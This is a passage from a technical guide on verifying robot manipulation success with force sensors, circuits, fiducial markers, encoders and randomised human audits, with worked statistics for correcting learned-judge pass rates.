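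The scooping study also tested whether the model could identify scoops that collected less than about 20 ml, which is closer to a completion check. With force data, the model caught 77.8% of these scoops, up from 55.5% without it, but it also wrongly flagged 43.7% of the larger scoops, up from 32.6%. If a small scoop counts as a failure, balanced accuracy rose only from about 0.61 to 0.67. Weighing the finished scoop would be a better check.

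Force is more convincing as a check on how the robot did the task. In another of Sun and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot had to find out whether a door was locked or merely stiff, and any wrist force above 15 newtons counted as damage to the handle. GPT-6 Astra damaged the handle in 10 of 20 attempts without force readings and in none with them. In one attempt without force readings, the related GPT-6.1 Sol correctly identified a locked door and reported success, but it had pulled with 25 newtons, a mistake that a picture of the closed door would not have shown.

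### Readings that look like success

A peg that jams in its hole can produce as much force as one that reaches the bottom. While testing the task board with their own robot, So and colleagues recorded such a case. The robot pushed the Ethernet plug with the intended 25 newtons, but the plug caught on the port. A rule based on force alone would have passed this attempt, even though the hand had not reached its target height and the board's circuit had not registered the plug. The robot tried again, and both the height and the circuit confirmed the insertion.

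Sun and colleagues' insertion tool reports that a part is seated only when the part reaches the requested depth, regardless of the force. If the part advances less than 1 mm in a second, the tool uses force to classify the failure. It reports a jam when the force is at least half the permitted maximum, and a stall when it is lower.

The depth must come from the hand's measured position. Many arms behave like a spring between the commanded position and the hand's actual position. On Sun and colleagues' arm, commanding a position 8 mm beyond a blocked hand produced a push of up to about 8 newtons. A rule that used the commanded position would overstate a jammed plug's depth by 8 mm.

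Drift can cause a false report of contact before the hand touches anything. The force estimate on that arm was about 2 newtons while the hand was moving through free air, so a threshold of 1 newton would have produced false reports. The contact threshold was 5 newtons for most movements and 8 for those with a collision guard. However, a high threshold misses light contact.

A bad connection can also pass the test if the robot's hand keeps pressing on the plug. If the plug touches its contacts only under pressure, the circuit closes during the attempt and opens when the hand lets go. The policy must therefore release the plug before the final reading.

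In a ForceBench task that involved turning a tap, one policy moved the handle to the required angle in 98 attempts and another did so in 45. The full rule also required that the gripper had let go and moved away and that the handle was still. Under that rule, the first policy had 35 successes and the second had 42, so checking only the angle would have ranked the wrong policy first. Sun and colleagues found that the public scoring program left out some of the release and clearance conditions described in the paper, so anyone who adopts a published check should read its code as well as its description.

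### A rule for one plug

Suppose a robot has to insert a plug that seats 12 mm deep, and a person normally needs about 15 newtons to push it in. The insertion succeeds if the plug goes fully in, stays there after the robot lets go, and the force on it never exceeds 30 newtons. These numbers are invented, and an engineer would replace them with measurements from good and bad insertions done by hand.

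A bare circuit would also close if a loose piece of metal touched both contacts. To prevent this false pass, the engineer can put a resistor of 1,000 ohms inside the plug and connect the socket through another of 1,000 ohms to a 3.3-volt supply. The voltage across the socket is then

*V* = 3.3 × *R* / (1,000 + *R*),

where *R* is the resistance between the contacts. The right plug gives 1.65 volts, an empty socket 3.3, and a piece of metal close to 0. If a similar plug contains a resistor of 2,200 ohms, it gives about 2.27 volts, so the same circuit can detect that wrong-object failure.

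The checking procedure is:

1. Before the attempt, confirm that the socket reads 3.3 volts, and zero the wrist sensor with the arm still.
2. Record the force throughout the attempt.
3. When the policy opens the gripper, record how far below the socket's entrance the plug's tip should be, based on the hand's measured height and the length of the plug.
4. After the policy stops, move the arm away without changing the gripper's opening.
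5. Record the socket's voltage for one second.

An attempt passes if the depth is at least 11.5 mm, the force never exceeded 30 newtons, and the voltage stays within 0.1 volts of 1.65 for the whole second. If the policy never opened the gripper, the attempt fails regardless of the other readings. The table shows how the rule treats other attempts:

| Depth at release | Highest force | Final voltage | Verdict and likely explanation |
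|---|---|---|---|
| 12 mm | 15 N | 1.65 V | Pass |
| 7 mm | 25 N | 3.3 V | Fail: the plug jammed partway |
| 0 mm | 25 N | 3.3 V | Fail: the robot pressed on the rim |
| 10 mm | 14 N | 1.65 V | Fail: the contacts touch, but the plug is not fully in |
| 12 mm | 38 N | 1.65 V | Fail: the robot pushed too hard |
| 12 mm | 15 N | 3.3 V | Review: the plug slipped in the fingers, or a wire broke |
| 12 mm | 15 N | 0 V | Review: something has short-circuited the socket |

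Requiring all three conditions reduces false passes but increases false fails. If each condition independently rejected 1% of good attempts, the rule would reject 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of them. The reduction in false passes is harder to calculate because the errors can have a common cause. If the depth check alone passed 10% of failed attempts and the circuit check alone passed 2%, requiring both would pass 0.2% only if their errors were independent. If every failed attempt that passed the circuit check also passed the depth check, requiring both would still pass 2%.

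This rule can still pass one kind of incomplete insertion. If the plug slides 2 mm up between the fingers, the hand can reach the right height while the plug is only 10 mm deep. The attempt would then pass if the contacts already touch at that depth. Placing the socket's contacts so that they close only in the last half-millimetre would prevent this. For a part that does not conduct, such as a wooden peg, a small switch at the bottom of the hole can detect full insertion, provided that nothing else can reach it.

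## Measuring position and identity with markers and encoders

Many instructions, such as opening a drawer or standing a cup on a shelf, concern where an object ends up or how far it moves. To check whether the robot has carried them out, an engineer can put a printed pattern on the object and watch it with a camera, or fit a sensor to the hinge or track the object moves on.

### How a printed square gives a position

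A fiducial marker is a printed pattern of known size that software can recognise and locate in a camera image. Two common kinds, AprilTag and ArUco, are black-and-white squares that look like coarse QR codes. The cells inside the border encode a number. If an engineer puts tag 7 on the middle drawer, reading a 7 identifies that drawer. The software calculates the tag's pose (its position and orientation) from the square's four corners.

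The camera has to be calibrated first. The engineer photographs a checkerboard of known spacing from several angles, and software works out the focal length and the distortion of the lens. Abbas, Aslam and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis and Improvements in AprilTag Based State Estimation*, describe what the AprilTag software then does:

1. It calculates how strongly, and in which direction, the brightness changes at each pixel.
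2. It groups pixels with similar changes and fits a straight line to each group.
3. It looks for lines that form a four-sided shape.
4. It reads the cells inside and keeps the shape only if they form a valid code.
5. It calculates the pose at which a square of the known size would have its corners at those points in the image.

The last step relies on perspective. A tag of side *s* that faces the camera from a distance *Z* appears

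*w* = *f s* / *Z*

pixels wide, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. With *f* = 900, a 40 mm tag that appears 72 pixels wide must be 500 mm away.

Locating a marker with a camera is a physical measurement because the software calculates the marker's pose from its corners using fixed geometry, without training on examples of success. The same corners always give the same pose. If the software finds no valid code, it normally returns nothing, whereas a learned judge usually gives a verdict anyway. Engineers can also estimate the error in advance from the tag's size and distance. But poor light, glare and blocked views affect both markers and visual judges, so a marker check can fail at the same time as a visual judge more easily than a scale can.

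### Distance, angle and blur

Suppose the software misjudges the tag's width by half a pixel. Rearranging the formula shows that an error of δ pixels changes the calculated distance by about *Z*²δ / (*f s*). The same error in the tag's place in the image shifts its sideways position by only *Z*δ / *f*. For the 40 mm tag:

| Distance | Width in image | Error in distance | Sideways error |
|---|---|---|---|
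| 0.5 m | 72 pixels | 3.5 mm | 0.3 mm |
| 1 m | 36 pixels | 14 mm | 0.6 mm |
| 2 m | 18 pixels | 56 mm | 1.1 mm |

A camera that checks a drawer should view it from above, so that the drawer slides across the picture instead of towards the lens.

Tests against more accurate instruments confirm that distance matters. In *BlobBoards*, Pritts, Sauer and colleagues (2026) photographed panels of tags from 1, 2 and 3 m and at angles up to edge-on. The AprilTag software found 74% of the tags, with a median position error of about 33 mm for 4 cm tags and 17 mm for 12 cm tags. An error of 33 mm is too large for checking whether a drawer is 54 mm open, so a small tag needs a camera much closer than in these tests.

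A tag is easiest to read head-on, but its tilt is hardest to measure at that angle. Tilting a square by an angle θ narrows its image by a factor of about cos θ, which hardly changes near zero. A 72-pixel tag loses only 0.3 pixels between 0 and 5 degrees, but 4.6 pixels between 45 and 50. The image also narrows equally whether the tag tips forwards or backwards, so the software can mistake the true tilt for its mirror image. Pritts and colleagues counted AprilTag orientation errors above 10 degrees and found 3 at 1 m, 27 at 2 m and 94 at 3 m.

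*quARtet Marker* (Wakiuchi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026) measured how viewing angle affects orientation error, using a 35 mm tag about 22 cm from the camera and the robot's commanded movements as the reference. The average error was 2.18 degrees head-on but only 0.15 to 0.6 degrees at oblique angles. The paper's new marker fits four smaller tags into the same area, each tilted by 18 degrees, so the camera always sees some of them at an oblique angle. This reduced the head-on orientation error to between 0.24 and 0.47 degrees, and the position error from 1.50 mm to 0.20 mm or less.

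Movement blurs the marker's pattern in the image. A drawer sliding at 0.3 metres per second travels 3 mm during a 0.01-second exposure. For the 40 mm tag at 1 m, this causes 2.7 pixels of blur, and each cell of a common AprilTag design is only 4.5 pixels wide. *LFTag* (2020) identifies blur as a frequent cause of missed markers in real use. Blur matters less when checking the final state, because the engineer can wait until everything is still.

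The camera's direction can cause larger errors than any of these. At 70 cm, an unnoticed turn of one degree moves the calculated position by 12 mm. Abbas and colleagues recorded errors of around 16 cm when the camera was 70 cm in front of the tag, 20 cm to one side and turned 20 degrees. Most of that error came from software that did not account for the turn, and a geometric correction removed much of it. Bolting the camera in place avoids the problem unless somebody knocks it. A second tag on the cabinet, which should never move, makes it possible to detect when the camera has been knocked.

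### Encoders, switches, motion capture and radio tags

An encoder measures how far a joint has turned or a slide has moved. A common type divides a full turn into 4,096 steps of about 0.09 degrees. On a door's hinge, one step corresponds to about 0.6 mm of travel at a handle 40 cm away. For a drawer, the encoder can sit on a spool whose cord unwinds as the drawer opens. With a spool of 10 mm radius, one step is about 0.015 mm, so slack in the cord or mounting usually causes more error than the encoder. The engineer should compare the reading with a ruler at several openings. Some encoders only count steps from wherever they were switched on, so they must be zeroed again after every power cut.

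A magnetic switch, like those in burglar alarms, is cheaper but gives less information. A magnet on the drawer closes a contact on the cabinet when the two are within a centimetre or so. The distance depends on their alignment and often differs by a few millimetres between opening and closing. The switch can show whether a drawer is shut, but it can't distinguish an opening of 54 mm from one of 30 mm.

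Motion capture uses several infrared cameras in known positions to track small reflective spheres. Each camera gives the direction of a sphere, and the point where the directions meet gives its position. Tourani, Avşar and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Potential of iMarkers*, report an error below a millimetre for their system. Pritts and colleagues estimated an uncertainty of 0.68 mm after allowing for how the spheres and panels were mounted. The spheres all look alike, so the system identifies an object by the arrangement of the spheres on it. Movement affects reflective markers less than it affects printed tags. In *Mobile MoCap* (2023), AprilTag position errors grew as straight-line speed increased, while errors with reflective markers stayed about the same. But a typical installation is large. Wakiuchi and colleagues used six cameras and six spheres on each tracked object, and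 Abbas and colleagues used 16 cameras.

A radio tag is a chip with an antenna that sends an identifying number to a nearby reader. It shows which object is near the reader, but not the object's exact position or which way up it is. Short-range tags work over a few centimetres and long-range ones over several metres. The usual errors are missing a tag and picking up one from the next container. Radio tags are useful for telling apart two bottles that look and weigh the same but belong on different shelves. They work less well on batteries, because metal interferes with the signal.

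### Benchmarks that scored robots this way

*FurnitureBench* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used AprilTags to check whether a robot arm had assembled 3D-printed furniture. The robot earned one point for each pair of parts it joined. Software compared the parts' relative pose with the correct one and allowed up to 7 mm of error along each axis and about 16 degrees in the direction of each axis.

These limits allow only small errors in the tag measurements. The software calculates the second part's position relative to the first, so an error in the first part's measured orientation shifts the second part's apparent position. If the parts' centres are 100 mm apart, an error of 2.18 degrees shifts that position by 3.8 mm, more than half of the tolerance.

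Heo and colleagues found that a single camera was often inaccurate and sometimes missed tags that were hidden or at an angle, so they used two cameras and put several tags on each part. The software discarded readings that differed from the previous five, then averaged the rest. Operators still had to correct wrong automatic rewards while collecting demonstrations. When the researchers tested trained policies, a person judged each completed stage.

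In *ROBEL*, Ahn, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured the object's movement directly. In one task, a three-fingered robot hand had to turn a valve-like object to a target angle. An attempt succeeded if the final error was below 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. In another task, the target kept moving, and the average error over the attempt had to be below 0.1 radians. The benchmark also counted how often the robot's joints came close to their position limits or exceeded safe speeds and currents. Some policies solved the task but often broke these safety limits, and measuring only the object's angle would not have revealed this.

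Neither FurnitureBench nor ROBEL used its measurements as a complete held-out check. People overruled the tag readings in FurnitureBench, and ROBEL included the object's angle in both the reward and the policy's input. On a real cabinet, encoders could measure the drawer positions that Luo and colleagues (2026) took from a simulator for their held-out check.

### A rule for one drawer

Suppose a cabinet has three drawers, each with an encoder, and the instruction is to open the middle one. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer stays open by at least 54 mm for two seconds and the gripper is clear of it.

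Luo and colleagues used the same 54 mm threshold in simulation and 6 cm on the real robot, but they did not require the gripper to let go. Their stricter rule for stacking cubes required the cube to rest on the block without touching the gripper for the last three control steps. These extra conditions make sense for drawers too, because some roll shut when released.

The procedure is:

1. Before the attempt, confirm that the middle drawer is shut and the upper one is at its marked position.
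2. Record all three encoders throughout.
3. When the policy stops, leave the arm where it is. Use its joint readings to check that the gripper is at least 30 mm from every drawer and handle.
4. Record the drawers for two more seconds and take the middle drawer's smallest opening.

The arm must not withdraw until after the reading, unlike with the scales, where it withdrew first. If the gripper were still hooked on the handle, withdrawing would pull the drawer further open and could make a failed attempt count as a success.

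If the encoder can be wrong by 1 mm, a reading of 54 mm could mean a true opening of 53 mm. An engineer selecting training examples can require a reading of 55 mm instead. An overhead camera and a 40 mm tag could replace the encoder. If two independent readings, one before the attempt and one after, each had a sideways error of 0.6 mm, the error in the opening would be about 0.8 mm.

The table shows some possible results:

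| Middle drawer's opening | Upper drawer's movement | Gripper | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 mm | 0.5 mm out | Clear | Success |
| 61 mm | 0.5 mm out | On the handle | Failure: the robot may be holding the drawer open |
| 49 mm, after reaching 58 mm | None | Clear | Failure: the drawer rolled back |
| 0 mm | 35 mm out | Clear | Wrong-object failure |
| 61 mm | 35 mm out | Clear | Success with a side effect |
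| 61 mm | 30 mm in | Clear | Success with a side effect |

### Why the other drawers need sensors

If only the middle drawer had an encoder, the wrong-object failure in this table would look like an attempt in which the robot did nothing, and both successes with side effects would look like successes without them. During training, the recorded success rate could rise while the robot also learned to open the wrong drawer, as happened in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

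Rewarding a policy based on a sensor on the requested drawer doesn't fully prevent it from pulling out other drawers, because it gains nothing by leaving them alone. When Luo and colleagues rewarded the measured opening of the middle drawer, the share of attempts that pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out rose by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 15.7 points when the visual judge Robometer provided the reward.

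The 1 mm limit on other objects' movement was too strict in the drawer experiment, but the exact limit above that may matter little. Luo and colleagues tried thresholds from 5 to 40 mm, and the visual judge increased wrong-object failures at every one. Their definition of these failures counts only further opening, so they reported the upper drawer's net movement separately. A rule for a real cabinet should count movement in both directions, since pushing a drawer shut can also be a mistake.

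The other drawers don't need expensive sensors. If a drawer starts shut and should stay shut, a magnetic switch is enough to detect a clear opening. For loose objects, the engineer can use printed tags, or radio tags if all that matters is which container the object is in. It makes sense to first add sensors or tags to objects on which the robot could perform the same action, because a policy or judge could easily confuse them with the right one. Before the first attempt, somebody should move each object by hand and confirm that the right reading changes, because two swapped cables would make the check reward the wrong drawer.

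### When the gripper hides the marker

A gripper can easily hide a tag on the object it is holding. When Pritts and colleagues digitally covered 10% of each tag, including part of its border, the share of AprilTags detected fell from 74% to 11%. With 20% covered, the software detected none.

Their own marker replaces the square with hundreds of dots, and their software found 69% of the markers when half of each was covered. But it took about two seconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with 0.11 seconds for AprilTag on an ordinary processor. It also uses a trained network to match the dots before checking their geometry, so it doesn't rely only on fixed rules.

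Putting ordinary tags on several faces of the object is a simpler remedy. With any marker, the software must not reuse the last position it recorded before the gripper covered the marker, because an object that the robot carried away could then appear to be still in place. The rule should require a new reading once the gripper is clear, and treat an attempt without one as unmeasured.

### When the marker changes the task

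A policy can come to rely on the equipment used to check its work. ROBEL's policies received the object's measured angle, so they could not work unchanged on a valve without a sensor. Heo and colleagues withheld the calculated poses from their policies, but the printed tags were still on the furniture that the policies' cameras recorded. A policy could learn to aim for a tag's high-contrast square instead of recognising a table leg. The paper does not test for this, though it reports that a trained policy was sensitive to changes in background and camera position.

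An engineer can test whether the tags help the policy by removing them and having a person judge the results. If a policy succeeded in 80 of 100 attempts with tags and 60 of 100 without them, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 32. The score with tags would then overstate how well the robot handles ordinary objects.

Markers can also change how well a robot grips an object. Wakiuchi and colleagues had a gripper hold a 92 g block by the markers on its sides and swing it downwards. With the version of their marker that measured orientation best, the block slipped about a hundred times as far as with a flat tag, because the tilted surfaces left nothing flat to grip. Two other versions kept flat strips, which let the gripper hold the block, and their errors were only slightly larger when viewed head-on. Reflective spheres stick out even further, so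 they should go where the robot will not touch them.

Invisible markers could solve the visual problem. Tourani and colleagues made ArUco patterns from tiny liquid-crystal shells that reflect infrared, ultraviolet or polarised light. The ultraviolet version is transparent to the eye, and a colour-matched version blends into its background until a camera views it through a polarising filter. In tests of the colour-matched version, pose errors were 1.3% to 3.9% larger than with printed markers, and the maximum range was shorter. In near darkness, an infrared camera and lamp detected the infrared version in 14 of 18 images, while an ordinary camera detected a printed marker in one.

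These markers need a suitable camera and sometimes a special lamp. Tourani and colleagues did not test them with learned policies. The policy's camera may also record infrared light, so the engineer should check its images for the pattern with the lamp on.

Putting the marker out of the policy's view is often easier. A tag can go on the back of an object, facing a camera whose images the policy never receives, if the robot's own cameras won't see that side as it moves. For a drawer, the best place for an encoder is usually inside the cabinet, where it can measure how far the drawer is open without changing anything the robot sees or touches.

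## Inspecting a sample of attempts by eye

A sensor registers only what an engineer chose to measure. An encoder still reads a drawer's position correctly after the robot has cracked its handle, and a scale still weighs a towel correctly when it has a fresh oil stain. A person looking at the result can notice the damage, or a shortcut nobody anticipated. In a practical audit, people inspect a random sample of attempts, and an engineer uses their findings to check the automatic verdicts on the rest.

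### Setting up the audit

Inspectors need a written success condition before they see any attempts, because otherwise the behavior they see from the policy can influence what they accept. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, recommends publishing this condition word for word alongside the raw counts. *HandsOn* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, has a card for each task that lists the goal, the starting and final states, the time limit, the forbidden actions and the known shortcuts. The card also specifies evidence of completion besides the program's own success flag, such as an object's position or an image. Operators then recorded at least 20 trial attempts, including failures and borderline cases, and the task went ahead only if the labels matched that evidence at least 98% of the time. For the cabinet task, such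 a card would state whether a scratched drawer front counts as a failure.

A random-number generator should choose the attempts from a complete log that includes crashes and timeouts. An operator who chose them would probably pick too many that looked odd or impressive. If the inspector has to examine the scene itself, software should decide at random whether to select each attempt as it ends, before anyone resets the objects. An operator who knew in advance which attempts would be inspected might set them up more carefully. In *HandsOn*, reviewers check a random sample of about 20% of each batch, and all of the first batch of a new task.

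Inspectors should not know which policy they are judging, because they may score the one they expect to win more leniently. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), evaluators ran every policy once from the same starting arrangement, in random order and without knowing which was which, before moving to the next arrangement. Slow changes in lighting or wear therefore affected all the policies about equally. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) used the same design, and *SiMDex* (2026) had trained operators who were independent of the paper's authors run and score the attempts. But an inspector may still recognise a policy by the way it moves, as Arkhangelskiy's annotator often could. Judging from a photograph of the final scene avoids this problem when success depends only on the final state.

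The inspector should not see the learned judge's verdict either. Seeing it draws people towards the same answer, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a test of product recommendations, had this flaw because it displayed an AI judge's verdict.

A second person should judge some of the same attempts without seeing the first person's answers. In *HandsOn*, nobody reviews their own recordings, and a third person settles disagreements. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), one blinded scorer handled every attempt at a given task. This kept the standard consistent within the task but left no way to measure how often two people would have disagreed.

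The audit record should keep both original answers, the reason for any disagreement and the final decision. If inspectors keep disagreeing about the same point, the success condition is probably vague, and they have to rewrite it and judge the earlier attempts again. They also need to be able to answer "cannot tell", so that they don't record a guess as a fact. The checklist in *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026) adds what a later reviewer would need: a description of the starting scene, the video, the robot's logs and the score.

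### How often people are wrong

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) measured human error in scoring 1,340 attempts by a low-cost arm to put a green ball in a basket. One operator, who knew which policy was running, scored each attempt as it happened. Cowling later compared the score sheet with the joint readings and video, which contradicted it in 27 attempts (2.0%). Sixteen recorded successes were failures, six recorded failures were successes, and five failures had the wrong description. Some of these mistakes were clerical, as the operator had swapped five pairs of neighbouring rows or entered them one row off.

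Against the corrected labels, the operator had a sensitivity of 0.987 (457/463) and a specificity of 0.982 (861/877). The best learned judge in FailBench had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, but a ball in a basket is easier to judge than most of that benchmark's tasks. Cowling's comparison could find only the mistakes that the recordings revealed.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models* reports a similar figure for harder tasks, such as setting a breakfast table. A separate group of people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real attempts. They disagreed with the original evaluators about success in 2.31% of cases, and about more detailed questions, such as whether the robot had dropped an apple, in 6.25%. If two people make mistakes independently at the same rate *e*, they disagree on a fraction 2*e*(1 − *e*) of attempts, so 2.31% implies that each person is wrong about 1.2% of the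 time. The real rate could be higher, because two people can make the same mistake.

An inspector's error rate of about 1% hardly affects an estimated success rate near 50%, but it can produce false alarms in a search for a rare failure. An inspector who wrongly fails 1.3% of 149 good attempts will report about two failures that never happened. A second person should therefore check every surprising failure as well as the random share.

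### How many attempts to inspect

Suppose a policy has learned an exploit, meaning a way to get a pass without doing the task, and uses it in a share *p* of its attempts. A random sample of *n* attempts misses the exploit completely with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching it at least once, the sample size must be at least

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

| Share of attempts with the exploit | Inspections needed |
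|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when inspectors find no failures. If the true rate were 4.9%, 60 inspections would find no failures only 5% of the time. So if 60 inspections find no failures, the rate is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of inspections gives almost the same limit.

The total number of attempts hardly matters, so 149 inspections are enough for a batch of 5,000 or 50,000. The audit needs more if the inspector sometimes fails to recognise the exploit. If an exploit occurs in 2% of attempts and the inspector notices it only four times in five, the inspector will find it in 1.6% of inspections, and the audit needs 186 inspections.

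Inspecting only passed attempts can reduce the work. If the judge passes 40% of attempts and always passes the exploit, an exploit that occurs in 2% of all attempts occurs in 5% of the passed ones, and inspecting 59 of those is enough for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But a sample of passed attempts contains no false fails, so it can't be used to measure the judge's sensitivity.

Estimating a success rate takes more inspections than catching an exploit once. The 95% margin of error is about

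1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is now the success rate. For a rate near 50%, 100 attempts give a margin of about 10 percentage points and 400 give about 5. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also suggests 100 real attempts for each policy, task and condition, but found that ten was the most common number in research on robot hands.

Cowling's repeat tests show that a score from ten attempts is imprecise. In 12 pairs of tests, the same checkpoint attempted the same ten arrangements of balls twice, and the two scores differed by an average of two successes. Two policies' scores would need to differ by about six successes out of ten before chance became an unlikely explanation.

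### Correcting a judge's pass rate

An audit sample can also correct the success rate that a learned judge reports. The judge's passes consist of true successes that it recognises and failures that it wrongly accepts:

pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives the correction formula used earlier for the battery task:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

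This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is using an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to AI models that judge text.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 in an audit before training. If it passes 60% of attempts, the true success rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 50%. After training, the pass rate rises to 80%, and the same calculation gives 83%.

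But the policy may now fail in ways that are harder for the judge to detect. If training has cut specificity to 0.40, the true rate is (0.80 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.40 − 1), or 67%, so success has risen by 17 points instead of 33. With a specificity of 0.25, the true rate would be 33%, so the policy would have become worse even though its pass rate rose by 20 points. Inspectors therefore have to repeat the audit on each new policy.

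Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this with judges of text. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers but only 1.09 for another's, where 1 means guessing. Applying the judge's error rates on one model to both models could produce a confident estimate that favoured the wrong one. Fiedler advises measuring the judge separately on each model before deciding whether the models can share a correction.

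The formula also magnifies small errors. Its denominator is 0.60 in the first example and 0.30 after specificity falls to 0.40, so a one-point error in the pass rate becomes an error of 1.7 points in the first case and 3.3 in the second. Errors in the measured sensitivity and specificity have a similar effect. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels for estimating specificity on one collection of films, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

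No correction can recover a problem that the judge never flags. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations with an AI agent that handled transactions, but people confirmed 23. The correction formula gave an estimate of zero or less.

Specificity becomes harder to measure as a policy improves. If 90% of attempts succeed, a random sample of 200 contains only about 20 failures, and a measured specificity of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Inspectors would need to inspect about 1,000 attempts to see 100 failures.

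### Combining many verdicts with few labels

A random audit sample already gives an unbiased estimate of the success rate, namely the share of inspected attempts that succeeded. Prediction-powered inference makes this estimate more precise by adding the judge's verdicts on attempts that nobody inspected. With 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

estimate = judge's pass rate on the uninspected attempts + average of (human label − judge's verdict) in the audit sample.

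Suppose the judge passes 80% of 5,000 uninspected attempts. Inspectors label another 200 and find 40 false passes and 13 false fails. On those 200, the inspectors' pass rate differs from the judge's by (13 − 40) / 200, or −13.5 percentage points, so the estimated success rate is 66.5%. This calculation doesn't require separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, but both groups of attempts must be random samples from the same policy under the same conditions.

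Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's random error:

√(variance of verdicts / *N* + variance of differences / *n*),

where *N* is the number of uninspected attempts and *n* the number of human labels. The method helps when the differences between labels and verdicts vary less than the labels themselves. If half of all attempts succeed and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, it is wrong 5% of the time. The standard error is then √(0.25/5,000 + 0.05/200), or 1.7 percentage points. With the 200 labels alone, it would be √(0.25/200), or 3.5 points. Matching the combined estimate without the judge would take about 830 labels.

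A poor judge can make the estimate less precise, so *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight. At a weight of 1 this is the original method, and at 0 it ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely verdicts and labels agree. The table shows standard errors in percentage points, again with 200 labels and 5,000 verdicts. For the correction formula, the 200 labels serve to measure sensitivity and specificity:

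| Sensitivity / specificity | True success rate | Labels alone | Correction formula | Original method | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.95 | 50% | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.90 / 0.70 | 50% | 3.5 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 / 0.40 | 67% | 3.3 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

When the judge is as poor as it was after training, the original method is slightly worse than ignoring the judge. Even the best weight reduces the error by only 6%. The correction formula does worse than the labels alone in both lower rows. The formula is more useful when the labelled attempts are not a random sample, for instance because inspectors looked at extra failures to measure specificity.

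By Chen, Guo and Li's rule of thumb, when verdicts greatly outnumber labels, they reduce the number of labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between verdicts and labels. For the judges in the table, the reductions are about 81%, 38% and 13%. With few labels, though, the weight is uncertain. For normally distributed scores, *No Free Lunch* (2025) calculates that a weight estimated from the same *n* labels helps only if the correlation exceeds about 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.07 for 200 labels and 0.24 for 20. Pass/fail verdicts are not normally distributed, so these limits are only a guide.

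In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used prediction-powered inference to evaluate robot policies, taking the predictions from a simulator instead of a learned judge. In one test, a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate had to do the same with other objects. People scored five real attempts with each object from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success, with partial credit in between, and averaged the scores. The researchers paired the averages for 60 objects with simulations of the same objects, then added simulations of up to 700 others.

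Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the combined method needed over 25% fewer real tests to get an equally narrow confidence interval. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, it needed over 20% fewer. When the researchers tested that policy only from three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations did not reduce the number of real tests needed. The savings are smaller than the rule of thumb suggests, probably because Badithela and colleagues used the original, unweighted method and confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples.

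The same approach should work with a learned judge if inspectors first measure how well its verdicts match their own. However, the approach improves only the estimate of the overall success rate. It doesn't identify which of the 5,000 verdicts are wrong, so it can't be used to clean up a set of training examples.

### Human evaluation on a larger scale

Several projects have had people evaluate robots across many tasks or laboratories. In Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues' *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven universities compared seven general-purpose policies on the same type of robot arm. A central server assigned two policies at random and gave the evaluator only their network addresses. The evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction and ran both policies from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chose the better one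 and explained the choice in writing.

A statistical model turns such choices into a ranking. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, each policy has an ability score *s*, and the probability that an evaluator prefers policy A to policy B is

1 / (1 + exp(*s*_B − *s*_A)).

When A leads by one point, evaluators prefer A about 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to allow for tasks of different difficulty and policies that are better at some tasks than others.

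To check the rankings, evaluators also scored the other five policies after each of the 612 comparisons, for 4,284 attempts in all. The rankings from paired comparisons matched the full results better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. This check favours *RoboArena* somewhat, because the full results came from the same scenes and evaluators as the comparisons.

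A preference also doesn't show whether either policy succeeded, so an engineer who wants a success rate needs a pass/fail label as well. Evaluators often gave both policies the same progress score but preferred one because it moved faster or more confidently. *RoboColosseum* (2026) points out that because evaluators choose their own tasks, it is hard to isolate the effect of one condition, such as the camera angle. Atreya and colleagues did not test whether dishonest evaluators could distort the ranking.

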